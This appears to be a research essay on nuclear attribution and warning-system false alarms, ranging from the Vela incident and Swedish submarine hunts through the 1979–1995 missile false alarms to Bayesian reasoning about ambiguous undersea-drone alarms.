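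During a submarine hunt on 12 October 1982, the navy recorded 3 minutes and 47 seconds of a third sound, which it took to be a submarine. FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, concluded in 2008 that the source was probably the *Amalia*, a taxi boat. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes another recording from the hunt, on which the sonar operator reports a "certain submarine". Experts still disagree about that recording.

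At least one Soviet submarine did enter Swedish waters. U-137 ran aground near a Swedish naval base in 1981, and an official commission found in 1995 that it had entered deliberately and had been carrying nuclear weapons, The Independent reported. The commission also concluded that some of the other incidents clearly involved submarines, but that the evidence did not justify blaming Russia for them. Sweden could tell whose submarine U-137 was because it was stuck on the rocks, where officials could examine it and question its captain.

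Swedish officials had been more willing to name a culprit in the 1980s. A commission blamed the Soviet Union in 1983, but a Swedish government inquiry (2001) judged the chain of evidence weak and said nothing found since had strengthened it. The inquiry also quotes a 1987 report in which the head of the armed forces pointed to the Soviet Union while admitting there was no clear proof.

Better equipment has not removed the problem. Sweden searched the Stockholm archipelago for a week in October 2014. The Swedish Armed Forces' *The intelligence operation in the archipelago has ended* (2014) ruled out a conventional submarine but could not determine what the intruder was or where it came from. Three weeks later, *Confirmed submarine in the Stockholm archipelago* (2014) reported that further analysis had confirmed a submarine, still of unknown nationality. A photograph from 31 October also seemed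 to show a submarine. *We are absolutely sure of our conclusion* (2015) reports that the military took until April 2015 to establish that the object was a civilian work vessel.

The Swedish sensors mostly worked properly. The sounds were real, and the mistakes were in classifying them. Secrecy probably made those mistakes last longer, because biologists who might have recognised the animals could not hear the recordings. Wahlberg said that he and his colleague were the first civilians to hear them.

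### A flash with no confirmed owner

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. President Carter wrote in his diary that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

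Experts soon disagreed about whether the flash a satellite detected on 22 September 1979 was a nuclear explosion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a CIA-sponsored panel that in October 1979 found the signal consistent with one. The following spring, a White House panel decided that the flash was probably not nuclear and might have been caused by a small meteoroid. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, and some details of the flash were unusual. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the White House report a "whitewash", citing underwater sound that the navy's research laboratory had traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa.

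Debris could have settled whether the explosion was nuclear, but air force planes found none. The CIA sent staff to collect tree leaves in nearby countries, apparently also without success, according to the National Security Archive's account of both searches. A report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. The best evidence was iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days (*Remote Detection of Nuclear Activities*, Science & Global Security, 2018), so only about 3% of any produced on 22 September would have remained by 1 November.

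Later work has strengthened the case for a nuclear test. Wright and De Geer (2017) reanalysed the flash and found a meteoroid much less likely than the White House panel had thought. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, found that the sheep could have grazed under fallout from a small nuclear explosion, and that declassified letters about the underwater sound also supported a test. This analysis came 39 years after the flash, and some of the original acoustic reports were still secret. Hanks (2026), in *The Vela Incident*, still treats the cause as an open question, but a test now seems the better explanation.

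Nobody has officially established who carried it out. Burr and Cohen think Israel was most likely responsible, possibly with South African help. Governments sometimes have political reasons to leave an attribution question open, and Burr and Cohen explain why the White House had little incentive to answer this one. Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months earlier, and a finding against Israel could have led to sanctions and endangered the treaty.

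### Is it nuclear-armed?

Nobody can tell from a distance whether an underwater drone carries a nuclear warhead. Two metres of water reduce typical gamma radiation about a million-fold, so a detector would have to be almost touching the hull. A navy has to rely on what it knows about the type of vehicle, and even that may not be enough for Poseidon, because Putin said in his 2018 speech that the drones could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

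Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, argues that this kind of uncertainty can cause escalation before anyone has launched a weapon. He distinguishes false positives, in which a state mistakes a non-nuclear weapon for a nuclear one, from false negatives, in which it mistakes a nuclear weapon for a non-nuclear one.

A false positive can look like preparation for nuclear war. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. This belief helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

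A false negative can make a military operation look safer than it is. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. American intelligence saw the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so invasion planners seriously underestimated the island's defences. False negatives can also hide a warning. If Russia moved a nuclear-armed drone towards an enemy coast as a threat and the enemy failed to recognise it, Russia might conclude that the enemy had ignored the threat and do something more extreme.

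Acton thinks leaders may assume the worst when analysts are unsure. American officials did so about two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba in 1962, although they had little direct evidence that either was nuclear-armed.

Acton's report concentrates on aircraft and land-based missiles, so applying it to underwater drones is an inference. His historical cases ended without nuclear use, and he accepts that a false positive could make a state back down. He says the probability of escalation is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to estimate. But states have often been wrong or unsure about weapons before launch, while mistaking a conventional weapon in flight for a nuclear one is still a mostly theoretical danger.

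### Three routes to a false alarm

**A navy mistakes a harmless contact for a nuclear drone.** Suppose a slow, unfamiliar vehicle appears near a naval base during a crisis, just after a Russian submarine that carries nuclear drones has left port. The sonar operators know about the submarine, so they are more likely to interpret the contact as a weapon, much as the *Maddox*'s crew mistook propeller noise for torpedoes. The vehicle might instead be surveying the area or spying.

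Spying drones make this route more likely because their owners have good reason to stay silent. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects states to use uncrewed vessels more in the "gray zone", meaning hostile activity that stops short of open conflict. The vessels are getting harder to detect, and maritime law is unclear about how states may use them or respond to them. Baker thinks this could lead to unpredictable escalation, though she says it is not inevitable. If a government asked who owned the vehicle near its base, a spy and an attacker might both stay silent, so the government would learn very little from getting no answer.

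**Leaders blame a real explosion on the wrong state.** This is strictly a misattribution rather than a false alarm, but the accused state would face retaliation for an attack it had not made. If a nuclear weapon exploded in an American port during a confrontation with Russia, many people would immediately suspect Russia, but debris analysis would take days to produce even basic results. With no missiles in flight, the president could wait, but public pressure to respond would be enormous. In 1964 Johnson faced an election and did not wait for the evaluation Herrick had asked for.

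**A state reads drones near its missile submarines as preparation for a first strike.** The drones need not be armed. Missile submarines provide a second strike only while they stay hidden, so a state that found foreign drones following them might fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, warns that navies could misread the drones' behaviour and raise false alarms. She also expects the drones to create "use it or lose it" pressure, which people usually associate with land-based missiles.

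Britain would be especially exposed, because its only nuclear forces are missile submarines and often just one is at sea. In *Unstable, Uncertain, Unaware*, Layhe describes how drones could watch a narrow passage and alert more capable forces when a submarine went through. Even if the drones worked poorly, Britain might think its submarine had been found, or an adversary might think that Britain believed this, and either might then consider acting first.

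There are good reasons to doubt that drones will soon be able to track submarines reliably. Moltz (2012), in *Submarine and Autonomous Vessel Proliferation*, predicted that autonomous tracking technologies would probably be widely available within 20 years, or by about 2032. Baker acknowledges that underwater drones still need better endurance and sensors, and that sending data from deep water in real time is still a long way off. Layhe quotes two former British defence secretaries who said in 2016 that the oceans were still opaque after five decades of predictions to the contrary. However, even unreliable tracking could cause a false alarm if someone believed it worked.

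Misreading a harmless contact and misreading a drone near a submarine both seem more likely than blaming the wrong state for a nuclear explosion, because they require only ordinary drones and a nervous navy. There would also be more chance to correct these mistakes, because nobody would have been killed yet.

### Could investigators simply rule out everyone else?

Attribution may be easier than it seems, because very few states could build a weapon like Poseidon. Only Russia is known to have developed a reactor-driven drone, and it has only a few submarines that can carry one. North Korea has claimed test distances of 600 kilometres for the Haeil and 1,000 kilometres for a second version, so nobody would suspect either of crossing the Pacific by itself. If a Poseidon were captured intact, or tracked from the *Belgorod*, there would be little doubt that it was Russian.

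This reasoning is much weaker if the explosion is the only evidence. Any of the nine nuclear-armed states might be able to put a warhead in a torpedo, a modified commercial drone or an ordinary ship, and the damage to a harbour could look similar. A yield of several megatons would narrow the list, because few states have tested weapons that large, but a yield of 10 kilotons would not. Even if investigators suspected a Poseidon, its range would not help much in locating the launch point. Ten thousand kilometres is a quarter of the way around the Earth, so the weapon could have started from almost any sea in half the world.

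The Vela case also shows that a short list of suspects can mislead. South Africa was an obvious suspect in 1979 because it was the only state in the region close to having a nuclear weapon. An interagency intelligence report that December considered several countries, including India, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, but its conclusions implied a South African test. Burr and Cohen write that American nuclear intelligence specialists already knew that South Africa lacked the expertise for such a small explosion. They think Israel received less attention partly because its nuclear programme was so sensitive and few American diplomats knew much about it.

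Before an explosion, knowing who could build a nuclear drone does not help to identify a faint contact that might be a survey vehicle or a school of fish. It could even make a false alarm worse, because if sonar operators wrongly classified the contact as a Poseidon, their government would be confident that Russia had sent a weapon when there was none.

### Deterring an anonymous attack

Attribution matters for deterrence because a state that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, covers a related case in which terrorists use nuclear material supplied by a state. One option is to threaten retaliation against any state whose material investigators identify. The article supports developing the best possible attribution methods but describes their deterrent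 value as uncertain. It recommends a broad policy that leaves the exact response ambiguous.

Supporters of a firm threat to retaliate can argue that attribution does not have to be perfect, because even a one-in-two chance of being identified might deter a government that would face nuclear retaliation. But the threat is believable only if the victim is willing to act on incomplete evidence. Requiring less proof makes it harder for an attacker to escape retaliation, but it also increases the danger to an innocent state. A third country might even stage an attack in the hope of making two of its rivals fight each other.

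By staying ambiguous, the victim avoids committing itself to a fixed standard of proof, but it also leaves an innocent state unsure whether it is about to be attacked. That state might put its own forces on alert, which could make it look guilty. A country with missile submarines safely at sea can reduce this danger by waiting for laboratory results, because one explosion in a harbour would not destroy its ability to retaliate weeks later.

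## What caused past false alarms, and what stopped them?

No public record describes a nuclear alert over an underwater drone, so the evidence on how warning systems fail comes from false alarms about missiles. Writers on nuclear risk most often cite four: American alarms in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. Officials in Washington wrote detailed accounts of the American alarms within weeks, and many of those papers are now public. For the other two, outsiders rely on interviews and later retellings, so the timings are much less certain.

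### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a Soviet missile attack on North America, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD had been testing software on its live computers, and a simulated attack had passed into the display staff used for real warnings. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

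The best record is *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file in which William Odom, a military aide, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

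The raw sensor data showed that the warning was false. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed discrepancies like these within a minute. According to Brown, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two counts may start at different points.

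Two popular accounts, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (David Wright, 2015) and *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019), report that American bomber and missile forces went on alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing a secret memo to a president who could check it, although he did have a motive to sound reassuring.

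Wright also repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack came from test software and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

The most famous story about the 1979 alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the Archive dates it to 9 November 1979. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons,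 AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, connects it with the June 1980 alarm. The hour at least fits, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards it got an entire test facility away from the live system, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress.

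### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to SAC, the Pentagon and a backup command centre to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages apparently began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to the others.

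The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig's reconstruction, which combines several records that do not fully agree, runs as follows:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 of them 18 seconds later |
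| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC tells crews to stop the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
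| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and each command post was receiving different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, reports that the Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 missiles as having already hit their targets.

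It is harder to explain why the alarm then lasted another half hour. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, because NORAD had already reported that there was no attack and the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. Calling the conference also triggered the launch of the Pacific command aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours.

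Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers came back. New software meant to stop them did not work. SAC started its bombers' engines again, although by then everyone knew that the system was producing errors. The conference ended about four minutes after the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too. This is probably a mistake, since *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, puts the response below that level.

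The chip may not fully explain the false alarms. Podvig points out that a chip inserting random 2s could not have produced the count of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 shown on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

NORAD changed the format of the line checks and added a display of its outgoing messages. New instructions required SAC's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that the system was still reporting false events.

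### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early warning satellites. Relations with the West were very poor. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) mentions that new American missiles were due to arrive in Europe and that a NATO exercise was in preparation. Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

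A satellite detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the computer classified it as a missile launch from the United States, then reported four more launches. The alert registered at the system's highest confidence level, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026). The satellites' designers had been proud of leaving this assessment to a computer, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov telephoned headquarters and said the alarm was false.

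Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), a reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues, says Petrov made his decision less than five minutes after the alarm and describes it as largely a guess. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radars provided an independent check, but Petrov had to decide before they could settle the question. They would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and they showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

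Writers disagree about what his decision prevented. Nazir and Imtiaz think a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain given the political climate, and the broadcaster RFE/RL describes a chain of command that would have approved one. Chatham House, the London think tank, more cautiously calls the margin for error perhaps the slimmest of the period.

The Soviet Union probably would not have launched on warning, although the dramatic version of Petrov's story assumes it would have. Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. A satellite warning could lead to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to fire, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's bunker, and each could have rejected the alarm.

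Petrov therefore probably did not prevent a nuclear war alone. His call still mattered because it gave his superiors an early reason to doubt the computer. If he had confirmed the attack, they might have issued the preliminary command, and American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes Petrov as saying in 2004 that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

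### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. According to Inter Press Service, the launch looked like the start of an attack on Russian radars, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system.

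Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Most accounts agree that the operators kept tracking the rocket until they could see it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, so the uncertainty could not have lasted much longer than that. Russia has published nothing like the American memos, so outsiders cannot tell which officer called off the alert or whether Yeltsin ever seriously considered firing.

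### Sorting the causes

Several other alarms are less famous than these four. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

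| Cause | Alarm | What the sensors had detected | Time until staff judged it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise data in a live system | November 1979 | Nothing | 6 to 8 minutes |
| Hardware fault | June 1980 | Nothing | 2 to 3 minutes, though the alerts lasted 33 and 17 |
| Natural phenomenon | October 1960 | The Moon | Quickly, exact time unknown |
| Natural phenomenon | September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Under 5 minutes |
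| Real launch misread | March 1980 | Soviet training launches | About 5 minutes |
| Real launch misread | January 1995 | A research rocket | Less than 24 minutes |

Hart and Goldwater attribute the false alarm of October 1979 to a falling rocket body. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), one of three radars on the west coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts.

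Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined. Further investigation had made a decaying space object look less probable, and the radar's software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater, writing a year later, may have had better information, but they do not address this objection.

Operators found it easiest to dismiss alarms that began inside a computer, because satellite and radar data contradicted them from the start. When a sensor had detected something real, operators had to interpret it or wait for more data. They would usually face this harder task with an ambiguous undersea contact.

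### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. The equipment had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and nobody had done anything irrevocable. The senators defended even the order to start the bombers' engines, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and could not leave on a nuclear mission without many more decisions. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* still uses their report to defend America's land-based missiles against the charge that they are on a hair trigger. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that there is no known case of accidental war and that nuclear-armed states have spent vast resources on preventing unintended escalation.

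Brown also held this view, but he was more worried in private. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) suggested answers to public questions, including that human safeguards "will catch all false alerts". Earlier that month, he had told Carter in a memo that the situation was very serious and that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, although he still trusted the safeguards to prevent anything irreversible. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

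The case for luck starts with the fact that the false alarms did not coincide with other events that could have made them more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Wright adds that communications between the warning centre and the radars could also have broken down during a false alarm.

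In his memo, Brown put the number of Soviet missile test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If they were spread evenly, the chance that one would coincide with a given 33-minute alarm was about 1 in 300. That is small for any single alarm, but militaries hold more exercises in some periods than others, and a coincidence would do the most harm in a tense period.

The argument about political tension is weaker than it looks, because several false alarms came when tension was high. The alarms of June 1980 came six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov's came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. NORAD was also involved in false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though these warnings stayed almost unknown for decades. People dismissed all of these alarms, but none came while American and Soviet forces were fighting each other.

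The fact that people survived past false alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nobody would be left to write the history of a false alarm that ended in full-scale nuclear war, so the record can only include alarms that people survived. The record is also short. Even if one in ten serious alarms led to disaster, the chance of surviving all seven between October 1979 and January 1995 would be about even. General George Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention".

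None of the American false alarms reached a missile attack conference, the level at which the president joins, so at least one layer of protection was still unused each time. This counts in favour of the safeguards, but they did not always work as their defenders describe. On 3 June 1980, repeated denials from NORAD did not end the alarm, and on 6 June SAC's crews repeated a response that they had good reason to think was unnecessary. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators follow checklists, and the people who write the checklists assume that an attack could come at any minute.

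American safeguards could not control how Moscow reacted. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Frequent false alarms could also make a missed attack more likely. Brown worried that staff might learn to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system, since there had been "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed the data were false.

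Past false alarms are good evidence that the safeguards work against errors that begin inside computers, where working sensors can contradict the display. There is much less evidence that they work when sensors detect something real but ambiguous. The outcome in 1983 depended a good deal on one officer's guess, and too little is public about 1995 to judge how well the Russian system worked.

### What carries over to the sea

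Exercise data or a bad chip could corrupt an undersea warning system as easily as a missile warning system. A navy could use the same remedies, which are to test software on separate computers and to check communication lines with messages that don't look like attack warnings.

Checking a warning against a second sensor, which exposed those faults, would be much less useful for underwater drones. In 1979, the lack of radar detections was convincing because the radars would almost certainly have detected hundreds of real missiles. If a second hydrophone would detect a quiet drone only one time in five, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that no drone is there. A different type of sensor may be hours away on a ship or an aircraft.

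Petrov's reasoning would not help much with underwater drones either. He doubted the alarm because five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war. A single drone approaching a harbour is a plausible attack, so a low number would not be a reason to doubt the alarm.

A missile alarm can also be dismissed once the predicted impact time passes. Petrov could relax after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed and had not. There is no equivalent time after which a suspected drone can be ruled out. SAC's crews spent about half an hour on board their aircraft on 3 June 1980, but keeping bombers ready for days over an unexplained sound would exhaust the crews, and the other side would probably notice.

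Advance notice could prevent some alarms over real tests if it reached the people watching the sensors, which it did not in 1995. Russia gives no notice of Poseidon tests, so a sonar crew that detected one would have no announcement to check it against.

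## How much belief does an ambiguous alarm deserve?

A sonar crew that picked up an unannounced Poseidon test would have to judge how likely it was to be an attack. Bayes' rule shows how to calculate that probability from the quality of the sensor and the base rate, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor could give far more false alarms than true ones.

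### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the chance that one is happening divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3. When a sensor raises an alarm,

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the alarm points to an attack. It is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there isn't.

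The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Sensor A catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999 before the alarm and 9,900 to 99,999 after it, a chance of about 9%.

Counting days gives the same answer. In 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and sensor A would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or about one in eleven, would be real. This is true even though the sensor gives a false alarm only once in 27 years on average.

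At 9%, an attack is too likely to ignore, but retaliating would probably mean starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. It makes more sense to look for further evidence. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell model this choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader at once or wait for more information.

Suppose that sensor B, which is just as good as A, also raises an alarm. If its errors are fully independent of A's, the odds rise by another factor of 9,900 and the chance of attack becomes 99.9%. But if B repeats half of A's false alarms, the odds rise only by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, and the chance of attack becomes 16%.

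Sensors can share errors in ways that are hard to detect from their output. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground stations supply data to both the American system for regional missile warnings and the one for attacks on North America, so bad data could affect both. If both systems gave a warning, the second would look like confirmation but might add little evidence to the first.

Silence from sensor B would also be evidence. If B would detect 99% of attacks and detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 9% to 0.1%. If B is a hydrophone that would detect a quiet drone only one time in five, its silence lowers the chance to about 7%.

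### How a crisis changes the answer

Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000. After the same alarm from sensor A, the chance of attack is now 91%, although the sensor hasn't changed. The table shows how the starting chance and shared errors together affect the chance of attack after an alarm.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
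|---|---|---|
| Alarm from A alone | 9% | 91% |
| A and B, with B repeating 50% of A's false alarms | 16% | 95% |
| A and B, with B repeating 10% | 49% | 99% |
| A and B, with B repeating 1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| A and B, fully independent | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A starting chance of 1 in 1,000 is not extreme for a crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, as Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Spread evenly over the 13 days of the crisis, those odds would be 3% to 5% a day, though Kennedy was not estimating the chance of a surprise nuclear attack.

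An unexplained explosion at sea could raise the starting chance in the same way. Suppose a blast sinks a warship during a confrontation with Russia, and nobody knows whether the cause was a mine, a faulty torpedo or an attack. Officials decide that a nuclear attack that day is 100 times more likely than usual. A few hours later, sensor A gives a false alarm of the kind it produces every few decades. The officials now put the chance of attack at 91%, whereas the same alarm a day earlier would have led them to put it at 9%.

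It is reasonable to be more worried after an explosion, and Bayes' rule requires it if explosions tend to come before attacks, but nobody has data on how much more worried to be. If the officials had raised the starting chance of an attack only tenfold, the same alarm would mean a 50% probability of attack. If the explosion was an accident, it gave them no reason to take the alarm more seriously.

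Sensors and their operators may also give more false alarms in a crisis, as on the *Maddox*. If sensor A gave ten times as many false alarms as usual, its likelihood ratio would fall to 990 and the chance of attack would drop from 91% to about 50%. Officials who used the peacetime false alarm rate would be far too confident that an attack was under way.

Another mistake is to count the crisis twice, once as a reason to expect an attack and again as confirmation of the alarm. American procedures may have allowed something close to this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair warned that political tension combined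 with one false sensor alarm could have convinced NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

According to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a positive sign of attack. An explosion on the seabed that cut the cable to a group of hydrophones could both raise tension and silence the sensors, and officials might count that single event as two warning signs. This is an inference from Blair's account of missile warning, and the current rules are secret.

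The country under suspicion might not know there was a crisis. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes "one-sided tensions", in which a false alarm or similar incident makes one state feel threatened while the other notices nothing. If Russia had nothing to do with the explosion, it might continue routine submarine patrols that now looked sinister to the other side.

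### Why nobody can measure the base rate

No state has ever attacked another nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, so analysts cannot estimate the probability of such an attack by counting past cases, as insurers can for house fires. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that experience provides little direct evidence for estimating that probability.

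Years without a nuclear war provide only a little evidence about the risk of one. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia rule out an annual risk above 8%, at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation for the 71 years since 1955, when Hellman dates the start of nuclear deterrence, gives a limit of about 4%. A lower risk could still be serious and fit the record, since at 1% a year the chance of getting through all 71 years without a war would have been about even.

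An average over several decades would also be a poor guide to the risk today. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. A warning officer needs to know the chance of an attack on a particular day. For an undersea contact, that means the chance of an attack by underwater drone, and no such attack has ever happened.

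An unknown base rate makes any statement of confidence hard to interpret. If engineers tested sensor A on equal numbers of attacks and harmless days, 99.99% of its alarms would be correct. A program that learned from the same data might then give an alarm a score of 99.99%, even though at a real-world base rate of 1 in 100,000 the alarm would have only a 9% chance of being correct.

Correcting the score requires a base rate that nobody knows. If experts could say only that the daily chance of attack was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack after the same alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. They could average their guesses, but the highest would dominate the result. Giving equal weight to 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 produces a 27% chance of attack after the alarm, three times what the middle guess alone would give.

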